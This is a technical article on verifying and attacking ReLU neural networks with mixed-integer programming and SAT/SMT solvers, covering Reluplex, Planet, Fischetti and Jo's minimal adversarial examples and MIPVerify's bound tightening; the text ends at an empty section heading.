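# Verifying and attacking neural networks with integer programming and SAT solvers

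## What is being verified, and the solvers that do it

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set, or to find an input in that set on which it does not. Testing can only find such an input. The most studied requirement is robustness, meaning that a classifier that labels an image correctly should keep giving that label when someone alters the image slightly. Ordinary training does not ensure robustness. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small alterations to an input can change a network's answer, and they call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

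One way to verify a network is to write it as a problem for a general-purpose solver. After training, the weights are constants, so the network is a fixed piece of arithmetic. A mixed-integer linear program can express that arithmetic exactly if the network's only non-linear step is max(0, a), and a Boolean formula can do so if the weights and activations take only two values. Solvers for both kinds of problem existed long before neural network verification. The difficulty is size, since the earliest attempts handled a few neurons and useful networks have thousands or more.

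### The two robustness questions

A feed-forward ReLU classifier takes in a list of numbers (for a greyscale image, one brightness between 0 and 1 per pixel) and passes them through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the results and a constant, the bias, to get a sum a. It outputs max(0, a), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active when a is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If one fixes which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a single linear function. Verification is hard because the pattern of active neurons is not known in advance, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

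Let x be a correctly classified input and ε the perturbation radius. The perturbation set usually contains every x′ whose pixels each lie between 0 and 1 and differ from those of x by at most ε. The largest change to any one pixel is the l-infinity distance between x and x′. This distance suits solvers because linear constraints are enough to describe the set.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state the two questions that recur in this field. The first is whether the set contains an x′ for which some wrong class outscores the right one. The second is how far the nearest such x′ is from x, regardless of ε. That distance is the minimum adversarial distortion, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call the maximal safe radius in *When to Trust AI*.

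A program that answers the yes-or-no question can also approximate the distance by binary search. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) did this for 100 inputs to a small collision-prediction network, searching between 0 and 0.05 to a precision of 0.002. Each input took five halvings, for a total of 500 verification problems.

Asking the yes-or-no question for every input in a test set gives two percentages. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any adversarial example within ε. Adversarial error is the share that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε. The two add up to 100% only if the verifier settles every input.

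### Attacks and proofs

The usual way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the perturbation set, computes which small change to the input would most increase the network's error, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the set if the step has left it, and repeats. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example found this way by running the network on it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

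A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows why. Let the neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and let the output be y = h₁ − h₂. The output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. Suppose the original input is 0, ε is 1, and any output above 0.4 counts as a misclassification. Every allowed x above 0.4 is then an adversarial example. But if PGD starts at −0.5, both neurons are inactive, the gradient is zero, and the attack never moves. Restarting from a positive x would find an adversarial example here, but nobody can try every starting point in a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons. Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that withstood the attacks available at the time but failed against newer ones.

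If the threshold is raised to 0.6, no adversarial example exists, and the task is to prove this. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. This gives bounds of 0 to 1 for h₁ and 0 to 0.5 for h₂, so y is at most 1, which is too loose for a proof because it exceeds 0.6. Ehlers used a tighter approximation. If a neuron's sum c lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output d satisfies d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l). These inequalities enclose the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. In the example they give h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the largest y that the constraints permit is 0.75, at x = 0.5, which is closer but still above 0.6.

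An incomplete verifier stops at this point and returns "undecided". It analyzes an over-approximation of the network, so its proofs are valid, but it cannot verify some inputs that are robust. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y cannot exceed 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ equals x exactly and the bound on y drops to 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

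Given enough time, a complete verifier returns a proof or an adversarial example for every input. Under a time limit, it leaves some inputs undecided, as an incomplete verifier does, but it will settle more of them if the limit is longer. Incomplete verifiers scale to larger networks, and complete verifiers commonly use the incomplete verifiers' approximations in their search.

The amount of splitting depends on how many neurons are unstable, meaning their sums can take either sign within the perturbation set. Both neurons in the example are unstable. If ε were 0.3, the second neuron's sum would always be negative, so a verifier could replace its output with 0 from the start.

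### How an integer-programming solver works

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. One example is to maximise 5x + 4y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers.

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The resulting problem, called the linear relaxation, has its optimum at x = 3, y = 1.5, with value 21. No whole-number solution can have a value above 21, but y = 1.5 is not allowed, so the solver branches into two cases, y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2. With y ≥ 2, the relaxation gives x = 2, y = 2 and value 18. These are whole numbers, so this becomes the best solution so far. With y ≤ 1, the relaxation gives x = 3⅓, y = 1 and value 20⅔. The true optimum must therefore lie between 18 and 20⅔, and the difference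 between these bounds is called the gap.

The solver then branches on x. For x ≥ 4 it finds x = 4, y = 0, with value 20. For x ≤ 3 the relaxation's value is at most 19, so the solver discards, or prunes, that branch without searching it. The solver has now proved that 20 is optimal by solving five linear programs. This method is called branch and bound, and commercial solvers such as Gurobi add many other techniques to it.

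In verification, the expression to maximise can be the margin by which a wrong class outscores the right one. The solver doesn't have to find the exact maximum, because an upper bound below zero proves robustness and any feasible solution above zero is an adversarial example. The search is efficient only if the relaxation is tight, since a loose one prunes little and leaves the solver trying nearly every combination.

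### SAT solvers, and what SMT adds

A SAT solver works on Boolean variables only. Its input is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or their negations, and it looks for an assignment that makes all the clauses true. Consider four clauses over p, q and r:

- not p, or q
- not p, or r
- not q, or not r
- p or q

The solver guesses that p is true. The first clause then forces q to be true, and the second forces r to be true, a process called unit propagation. The third clause now fails. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess about p and adds a new clause, "not p", to the list, which is called clause learning. With p false, the fourth clause forces q to be true and the third forces r to be false, which satisfies all the clauses. If the list also had a fifth clause, "not q, or r", propagation would run into another conflict with no guess left to undo, proving that no solution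 exists.

The learned clause saves no work in a problem this small. But if the problem had thousands of other variables, a solver without the clause would reach the same dead end again under each combination of their values.

This language cannot directly express real numbers or weighted sums. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds them by pairing a SAT solver with a second program that handles, for example, linear arithmetic. Suppose the formula is "x ≥ 2, and either x ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3". The SAT solver treats the three inequalities as Boolean variables, ignoring their arithmetic meaning, and might set x ≤ 1 to true. The arithmetic program finds that x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1 cannot both hold, so the SAT solver adds a clause forbidding the pair and tries y ≥ 3 instead. A ReLU fits naturally into SMT as an "or" between its active and inactive cases. However, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed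 in *Reluplex* that a standard SMT solver can end up going through the 2ⁿ combinations of cases for n ReLUs, in practice as well as in theory.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues argued that some such blow-up is unavoidable in the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a hint that lets one check it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would also give a fast method for everything else in NP, including SAT. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

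The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, and each clause with three terms becomes a neuron computing 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all are 0. A final neuron adds the outputs of the m clause neurons. Its output can equal m if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so any method that can decide whether the network can produce a given output can also solve SAT.

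However, network inputs are real numbers and could take values such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that it let intermediate values through. They replaced it with |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and is zero only at 0 and 1. They also fixed the other half of the proof, which had used the input itself as the hint without showing that a suitable input can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons, because once the pattern is known, a linear program finds the input in polynomial time.

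The problem remains hard even under severe restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide, as long as they can be deep. So we are unlikely to find a convenient class of architectures that is always easy to verify.

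The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, including those built to encode a hard formula, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange's proof shows that the difficulty depends on the number of ReLUs, since the problem is solvable in polynomial time when that number is fixed. Only unstable ReLUs matter, because a verifier can replace stable ones with linear functions. A network with 100,000 ReLUs of which 20 are unstable requires at most 2²⁰ linear programs, about a million, while one with 300 unstable ReLUs could in principle require 2³⁰⁰. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on ε and on how the network was trained, so the same architecture can be easy to verify at one radius and infeasible at another.

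A pattern of active neurons is a short certificate that an adversarial example exists, but no comparably short certificate of robustness is known in general, and proofs of robustness can be very large.

### Verifiers up to 2017

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella made an early attempt at verification in 2010 with a network of three hidden neurons. The network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from six joint angles. They enclosed its neurons' smooth logistic curve in a staircase of boxes, then passed the problem to a solver called HySAT. Whenever the solver returned a false alarm, they made the boxes smaller and tried again. In about six seconds on a 2.13 GHz desktop machine, they proved that the prediction never leaves the range ±0.575 metres, which is wider than the safe range of ±0.35. For one looser bound,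 making the boxes a hundred times finer raised the solving time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours. According to Katz and colleagues, the pair's 2012 work reached at most 20 hidden neurons.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, raised the limit to 300 ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, which repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent. If the sum is 0 and the output is 0.5, for example, it changes one to match the other and then repairs any other constraints this violates. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was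 active or inactive.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Given eight easy queries and a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved them all, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best SMT solvers solved two each. Gurobi quickly solved the three that it could handle without splitting into cases, and ran out of time on the other five.

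Reluplex then proved for 42 of the networks that an intruder directly ahead never produces the advice "clear of conflict". This took just under eight hours in total and some 52,000 splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. It timed out on another property, which was tested on only one network. Proving robustness took much longer as the radius grew. Around one input, the proof took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. These networks also have only five inputs, while even a small image has hundreds. Tjeng and colleagues soon reported finding minimum adversarial distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

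Three other groups used MILP at about the same time. Cheng and colleagues, in *Maximum resilience of artificial neural networks*, looked for the largest perturbation a network tolerates. Lomuscio and Maganti checked whether a given set of outputs is reachable, and Dutta and colleagues computed the range of a network's outputs. All three methods are complete for piecewise-linear networks. Tjeng and colleagues point out that all three also bounded each neuron's sum by a single constant M in both directions, even where the true range was lopsided, which loosens the relaxation.

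Ehlers made more use of the relaxation. His tool, Planet, uses a SAT solver to choose which neurons are active and a linear program, built from the triangles described above, to reject bad partial choices early. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) confirms that this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. Planet also handles max-pooling, a layer common in image networks that passes on only the largest of several values.

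He tried Planet on a network of 1,341 nodes for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. Only 18 of the nodes were ReLUs, and 48 were max-pooling nodes. On a 1.6 GHz laptop, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing each pixel by up to 8%, with the border pixels fixed, could not make the network classify one particular "3" as a "4". When the limit was 12%, it had not produced an answer after four hours.

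Ehlers also ran Gurobi on the 500 collision-prediction problems, with a limit of one hour each. With the plain encoding, Gurobi took too long to be practical. When he added Planet's linear constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

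## Fischetti and Jo: optimal adversarial examples for small networks

Ehlers's runs with Gurobi suggested that a general-purpose solver could keep up with a purpose-built verifier if given the right constraints. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, examined the same possibility with another commercial solver, IBM's CPLEX, but used it to attack networks rather than certify them. Given an image, their program looks for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer, and it can prove that no smaller change would work. The journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (2018), adds experiments on how much effort to spend preparing the constraints. The networks were tiny, but most later work uses essentially the same encoding.

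### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Fischetti and Jo write a neuron's weighted sum a as the difference of two non-negative numbers, a = x − s. (Here x is the neuron's output, not an image.) If x or s is zero, then x equals max(0, a) and s is the amount by which a falls below zero. For example, if a = −2, then x = 0 and s = 2. But x = 1 and s = 3 also satisfy the equation, as does any other non-negative pair with the same difference, so the model needs another condition that forces x or s to be zero.

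Fischetti and Jo give each neuron a binary variable z to ensure that at least one of x and s is 0. If z = 1, x must be 0, and if z = 0, s must be 0. The condition x · s = 0 would express the same requirement, but it is not linear. Adding x + s to the quantity being minimised would not work either, because the solver could then reduce that quantity by choosing inputs that bring a closer to zero, and it would no longer be solving the original problem.

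Modern solvers accept such "if" rules directly. If they know that a lies between −M⁻ and M⁺, they can also convert the rules into x ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻z. These are big-M constraints, meaning that the binary variable switches each one on or off through a constant. When z = 1, the first forces x to 0, while the second only requires s ≤ M⁻, which is true anyway. Substituting s = x − a leaves four inequalities for each neuron:

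- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ a
- x ≤ M⁺(1 − z)
- x ≤ a + M⁻z

The four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. With z = 0, the second and fourth give x = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0. With z = 1, the first and third give x = 0, and the second requires a ≤ 0. If a = 0, both values of z are possible and give the same output.

Fischetti and Jo did not claim this model as new. They credit Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, with reaching it independently. Serra and his co-authors split each neuron into the same two parts to count the distinct linear functions in small MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) also use the four inequalities, with a single constant M in both places, in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. In *An analysis of optimization problems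 involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point to an even earlier precedent outside machine learning, a 2014 study of sewers by Joseph-Duran and colleagues that used max(0, x) to describe the overflow of waste water.

For a max-pooling unit with inputs y₁, …, yₜ and output x, Fischetti and Jo give each input a binary variable zᵢ and require exactly one of these variables to be 1. They also require x ≥ yᵢ for every input, and x ≤ yᵢ if zᵢ = 1. Suppose y₁ = 0.3 and y₂ = 0.7 are the only inputs. Setting z₁ = 1 would require x to be at most 0.3 and at least 0.7, so the solver must set z₂ = 1, which gives x = 0.7. Average pooling is linear, so it needs no binary variables.

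Tjeng and colleagues later wrote this rule with explicit constants, as x ≤ yᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)(u − lᵢ), where lᵢ is a lower bound on yᵢ and u is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. They also drop any input whose upper bound is no higher than another input's lower bound, since the maximum doesn't depend on it.

Repeating these constraints for every unit and requiring each pixel to lie between 0 and 1 gives a model of the whole network. Once the pixels are fixed, the constraints force each neuron's output to be the value the network would compute. Any image therefore yields a feasible solution, whereas in many other big-M models it is hard to find even one. Fischetti and Jo suggest using gradient descent to find a good starting image and then letting the solver improve it, but they did not try this. The model cannot be used to train a network, because the weights would then be unknowns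 too, and the constraints would multiply them by neuron outputs that are also unknown.

### Why the constants matter

Any sufficiently large M⁻ and M⁺ give a correct model, but some choices make it too hard for a solver. Branch and bound starts from the linear relaxation, in which z may take any value between 0 and 1, and the constants determine how much the relaxed neuron can differ from the real one.

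For example, if a neuron's sum a ranges from −1 to 3, then M⁻ = 1 and M⁺ = 3. At a = 1, the true output is 1. In the relaxation, the solver can set z = 0.5. The third inequality then becomes x ≤ 3 × 0.5 and the fourth becomes x ≤ 1 + 0.5, so x can be as large as 1.5. If we replace both constants with M = 3, which is also valid, and set z = 1/3, both inequalities become x ≤ 2. The possible overestimate doubles from 0.5 to 1.

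In general, the largest relaxed output is M⁺(a + M⁻)/(M⁺ + M⁻). This is the upper edge of the triangle that Ehlers used, so the big-M model with separate bounds includes his relaxation. With a single constant the formula becomes (a + M)/2, which grows without limit as M does. For M = 10,000, the relaxed output at a = 1 could be about 5,000. If a were known to stay between −1 and 1.5, the limit would fall to 1.2. If a were known never to be negative, the neuron would be stable and the model wouldn't need z.

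The overestimates feed into the next layer, where large weights can magnify them. In an attack problem, they let the relaxed network reach the wrong answer with a much smaller change to the image than the real network needs. The solver's lower bound on the change is then too weak to prune much.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess had already measured this effect in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). One of their test networks had 576 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. With M = 10,000 for every neuron, CPLEX took 478 seconds to prove that one image was robust to a small perturbation, using 12 threads on a cloud machine. Constants from interval arithmetic cut this to 187 seconds. When they also computed tighter constants by solving small integer programs over the preceding layers, and told the solver to branch on early layers first, the proof took 35 seconds. On easy problems,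 however, these last two measures took more time than they saved, and in one case raised the total from 0.3 seconds to 152.

### Tightening the bounds layer by layer

CPLEX can derive its own bounds by propagating the pixel range through the network, but Fischetti and Jo found them rather inaccurate. A small example shows how interval arithmetic can produce loose bounds. Let an input p range from −1 to 1, and let the first layer compute h₁ = max(0, p) and h₂ = max(0, −p). Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the two are never both positive, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. A second-layer neuron with the sum h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 is therefore always inactive, because its sum never exceeds −0.5. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of h₁ and h₂, so it gives the sum a range of −1.5 to 0.5 and classifies the neuron as unstable.

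Interval arithmetic does not account for such dependencies, so its bounds become looser with each layer. Plate and colleagues find that constants computed this way typically grow exponentially with depth.

Fischetti and Jo instead compute each neuron's bounds by optimisation, working from the first layer to the last. For each neuron, they keep the constraints for the earlier layers, remove those for the other neurons in its layer and for all later layers, and solve the remaining problem twice, once to maximise x, which gives M⁺, and once to maximise s, which gives M⁻. In the example above, the maximum of x for the second-layer neuron is 0, so the neuron is never active. They use each layer's new bounds in the problems for the next layer, so these problems also have tight constants.

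An auxiliary problem doesn't have to be solved to optimality. If the solver stops early, its upper bound on the maximum is still a valid constant, though looser than the best one. The problems for neurons in the same layer are independent, so several computers can solve them in parallel.

The bounds depend on the weights and on the range allowed for each pixel, but not on any particular image. Fischetti and Jo therefore computed them once per network, with every pixel varying from 0 to 1, and saved them in a file for all later runs.

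*DCEmbed* (2026), a paper on optimising over trained networks, still uses the big-M encoding and layer-by-layer tightening as baselines for its own method. Researchers continue to study how much tightening is worth doing. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) weighed tighter bounds against the effort of solving the resulting models. They considered finding the bounds with full integer programs and with linear relaxations, which take less computation.

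### The attack

The attack starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and aims for a particular wrong digit, the true digit plus 5, modulo 10. A "0" must become a "5", for example, and a "6" must become a "1". Fischetti and Jo also require the target digit's score to exceed every other score by at least 20%, which takes nine linear constraints of the form x_target ≥ 1.2 · x_other. A ratio makes sense here because their equations apply a ReLU to the output layer as well, so no score is negative. (Strictly, an image that drove all ten scores to zero would satisfy these constraints too, but in the examples they show the target digit has the highest score.)

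Subject to these constraints, the solver minimises the l1 distance between the original and modified images, which is the sum of the absolute changes in all 784 pixels. Absolute values aren't linear, but a standard technique expresses them with linear constraints. Each pixel gets an extra variable d, and the constraints keep the pixel's change between −d and d. Because the solver minimises the sum of the d's, each d equals the absolute change at the optimum.

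The l1 distance does not penalize concentrating the change in a few pixels, and the optimal attacks often do so. In some of the examples, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was enough to produce the wrong digit. Fischetti and Jo then added a limit of 0.2 on the change to any pixel. The attack still succeeded on the images they show, but it had to alter more pixels. In both cases the altered pixels formed patterns quite unlike the noise that standard attacks add.

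The optimum is the l1 distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to one chosen wrong digit with a 20% margin. This is not quite the minimum adversarial distortion in l1 distance, because the margin rules out some closer images and another wrong digit may be closer. To find the minimum, one would drop the margin and repeat the run for all nine wrong digits.

Cheng and colleagues had minimised the same distance a few months earlier, but they also let the solver choose the starting image. Their result therefore applies to every input that the network classifies with a given confidence, which makes it much stronger but much harder to compute. Their largest such computation, for a driving-game network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, took 2,247 seconds with 360 parallel threads.

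Fischetti and Jo think the main advantage over earlier attacks is that conditions are easy to add, such as a margin between the scores, a cap on each pixel and a limit on the number of changed pixels. PGD already enforces a cap, but a required margin over all nine other scores is harder for a gradient method, which would usually add a penalty for violating it, with no guarantee that the final image complies. A limit on the number of changed pixels is harder still, because it is a combinatorial condition with no useful gradient. In an integer program, each of these conditions takes a few more linear constraints (with an extra binary variable per pixel for the count), and every solution the solver accepts satisfies all of them.

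The solver can also prove its solution optimal, which a gradient attack cannot do. Building an adversarial example for an MNIST network has since become routine for such solvers, and Gurobi's documentation includes it as a worked example, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

Fischetti and Jo also used the same model for feature visualisation, which means finding the image that most strongly activates a chosen hidden neuron. Researchers had done this by gradient ascent, which can get stuck at a local optimum. In a preliminary trial, Fischetti and Jo found that a gradient method often failed to find any image that activated the neuron, the same flat-gradient problem that can stop PGD. With tightened bounds, the solver found a provably optimal image for each neuron of a 24-neuron network within a second. Without them, it was more than ten times slower. The images showed no recognisable pattern,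 so the exact solutions were not very informative for this network.

### Results on five MNIST networks

For the main experiment, Fischetti and Jo trained five networks with 24 to 70 hidden neurons, which reached 93% to 96% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They attacked 100 training images per network with no cap on the pixel changes, once with CPLEX's own bounds and once with the tightened ones. They ran CPLEX 12.7 on a notebook with a four-core 2.3 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and stopped each run after 300 seconds. A run counts as solved only if CPLEX proved its adversarial example optimal. The average times count unfinished runs as 300 seconds and exclude the time spent tightening the bounds.

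| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved, CPLEX's bounds | Solved, tightened bounds | Average time, CPLEX's bounds | Average time, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

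Tightening made little difference on the smallest network but helped greatly on the others. On the 70-neuron network, it raised the share of instances solved from 7% to 67% and reduced the average gap between the best attack found and the proven lower bound from 72% to 11%. On the 46-neuron network, it cut the search from about 229,000 branch-and-bound nodes to 20,000.

The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The network with six layers of eight neurons was much easier to attack than the 20, 10, 8, 8 network, even though it has two more neurons. This is probably because its first layer is narrower. Eight neurons allow at most 256 activity patterns, while 20 allow about a million. Serra and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of linear regions in a whole network, which also shows that narrow early layers limit this number. Fischetti and Jo did not test whether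 the width of the first layer explains the difference.

The table somewhat overstates the advantage of the tightened model because it leaves out the time spent on tightening. This was negligible for the three smallest networks but took 1,112 seconds for the 54-neuron network and 4,913 seconds for the 70-neuron one. Judging by the average times, tightening saves time overall after about five images on the 54-neuron network and about 40 on the 70-neuron one. That is acceptable for attacking a whole test set, but not a single image.

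Fischetti and Jo therefore tried stopping each bound computation after one second. This cut the preparation to about 70 seconds for each of the two networks, and the time saved on the first image made up for it. The share of images solved stayed at 98% for the 54-neuron network and fell from 67% to 57% for the 70-neuron one. Stopping each computation before CPLEX began to branch gave almost identical results, so most of the benefit came from the relaxation at the start of each computation.

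To check whether proving exact optimality was the bottleneck, they ran another experiment in which they accepted any attack proved to be within 1% of the optimum and raised the time limit to an hour. With CPLEX's own bounds, 81 of the 100 runs on the 70-neuron network still hit the limit. With the one-second bounds, only 11 did, and the other 89 took 511 seconds on average. On the 54-neuron network, the average time fell from about half an hour to 50 seconds.

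Fischetti and Jo report solving times but no average distances, so their experiments show how fast the solver is but not how robust the networks are. The experiments are also hard to compare with those for Reluplex, which was tested on networks with five inputs instead of 784. Reluplex also usually had to search only part of the input space, while an attack with no cap on the pixel changes has to consider every possible image.

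For that attack, bounds over the whole pixel range are right, because the solver can turn the original image into any other. With each pixel's change capped at 0.2, Fischetti and Jo could have used narrower bounds, which would probably have made more neurons stable, but they did not.

The method was already too slow for somewhat larger networks, taking an hour or more on one with 104 hidden neurons in eight layers and on one with 186 in six. Fischetti and Jo recommended heuristics for such cases, although these would not prove optimality. Later researchers found ways to keep the proof. Tjeng and colleagues recomputed the bounds for each input, over its perturbation set only, and Anderson and colleagues derived stronger inequalities for the ReLU.

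## Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake: exact robustness of convolutional networks

Fischetti and Jo's bounds had to hold for every possible image. A robustness question concerns only the images within ε of one input, and on that much smaller set most neurons of a suitably trained network are stable. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier, MIPVerify, that recomputes the bounds for each input, removes the stable neurons and the classes that the bounds rule out, and passes the rest to an integer-programming solver. They presented the finished system at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019 and said it was the first to determine the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier when the change to each pixel is limited.

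Each unstable ReLU is still encoded with the four inequalities that Fischetti and Jo used. Convolutional layers need no new kind of constraint, because each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every position, and then applies a ReLU. Residual networks also add the input of one layer to the output of a later one, and this addition is linear too.

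### Bounds for one input at a time

The network in the earlier example has an input p between −1 and 1 and first-layer outputs h₁ = max(0, p) and h₂ = max(0, −p). If its second-layer neuron instead receives the sum h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, all three neurons are unstable over the whole range of p, so a model with reusable bounds needs three binary variables.

Now suppose the input to verify is p = 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so p stays between 0.3 and 0.7. In that range, h₁ always equals p, h₂ is always 0, and the third neuron's sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. All three neurons are therefore stable, so the network is linear over the range and the solver doesn't need to branch.

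But these bounds are valid for only one input. MIPVerify has to recompute them for each image, so it needs a much faster method than Fischetti and Jo's integer programs.

### Progressive tightening

MIPVerify can bound a neuron's sum in two ways. The faster is interval arithmetic, which takes only a few matrix operations. The slower optimises layer by layer, as Fischetti and Jo do, but solves linear programs instead of integer programs, with Ehlers's triangle replacing each unstable ReLU in the earlier layers. This gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but looser ones than Fischetti and Jo's method.

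According to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), bounding neurons this way takes two linear programs each, which scales badly to deep and large networks. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 107,496 ReLUs, so it would need nearly 215,000 linear programs per image.

Most of that work would be wasted. If interval arithmetic shows that a sum is never positive, the neuron's output is 0 whether the true upper bound is −0.1 or −5. A tighter bound can improve the model only if the neuron still appears to be unstable. MIPVerify therefore uses the following procedure for each ReLU, working from the first layer to the last:

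1. Set the lower bound l to −∞ and the upper bound u to ∞. Start with interval arithmetic.
2. Compute an upper bound and lower u to it if it is smaller. If u ≤ 0, stop, because the neuron is always inactive and its output is 0.
3. Compute a lower bound and raise l to it if it is larger. If l ≥ 0, stop, because the neuron is always active and its output equals its sum.
4. If the method was interval arithmetic, repeat steps 2 and 3 with linear programming. Otherwise stop and give the neuron a binary variable, with l and u as the constants in its big-M constraints.

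MIPVerify uses only interval arithmetic in the first layer. The pixels vary independently, so interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds.

Three possible second-layer neurons in the small network above, with p again between −1 and 1, show the different outcomes:

| Neuron's sum | Interval arithmetic | Linear programming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ − 2.5 | at most −0.5 | not needed | inactive |
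| h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 | at most −0.5 | inactive |
| h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | unstable |

For the first neuron, the procedure stops after one interval computation. The second appears unstable at first, but the relaxed constraints h₁ ≤ (p + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − p)/2 limit h₁ + h₂ to at most 1, so one linear program shows that the neuron is never active. The third is unstable, and its two linear programs don't tighten its bounds. The procedure solves three linear programs instead of six.

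Later experiments support the decision to stop at linear programs. Badilla and colleagues trained 96 fully connected MNIST networks and bounded their neurons with linear programs and with integer programs, allowing up to an hour per bound. The two sets of bounds were very similar, although the difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear-programming bound was twice the integer-programming bound.

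They then used the bounds in verification problems at ε = 0.18, with a one-hour limit and four cores of a 2.1 GHz Xeon processor. Bounds from integer programs let them solve the most problems to optimality and worked best for the deepest networks. But on networks with two layers of 800 neurons, the linear-programming bounds brought more problems to within 1% of the optimum and took much less time to compute. On shallow networks, even very crude bounds worked well.

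### Eliminating labels

MIPVerify uses the same kind of reasoning to drop classes. Suppose the correct class is "7" and its score lies between 4 and 6 over the perturbation set. A score between 2 and 5 for "1" could exceed that of "7", but a score for "0" that never goes above 3 can't, so MIPVerify drops "0". It also drops a wrong class whose score is always below that of another wrong class.

The final integer program tests whether any image in the perturbation set gives one of the remaining wrong classes a higher score than the correct one. The constraints that encode a maximum use one binary variable per remaining class, so eliminating classes makes this program smaller as well.

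MIPVerify can also find the adversarial example closest to an input. The l1 and l-infinity distances keep the problem linear, while the Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic and requires a solver that supports quadratic objectives. The perturbation set can be any union of sets described by linear constraints, not just a box around the input. This includes certain blurs of the original image.

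### What each step contributes

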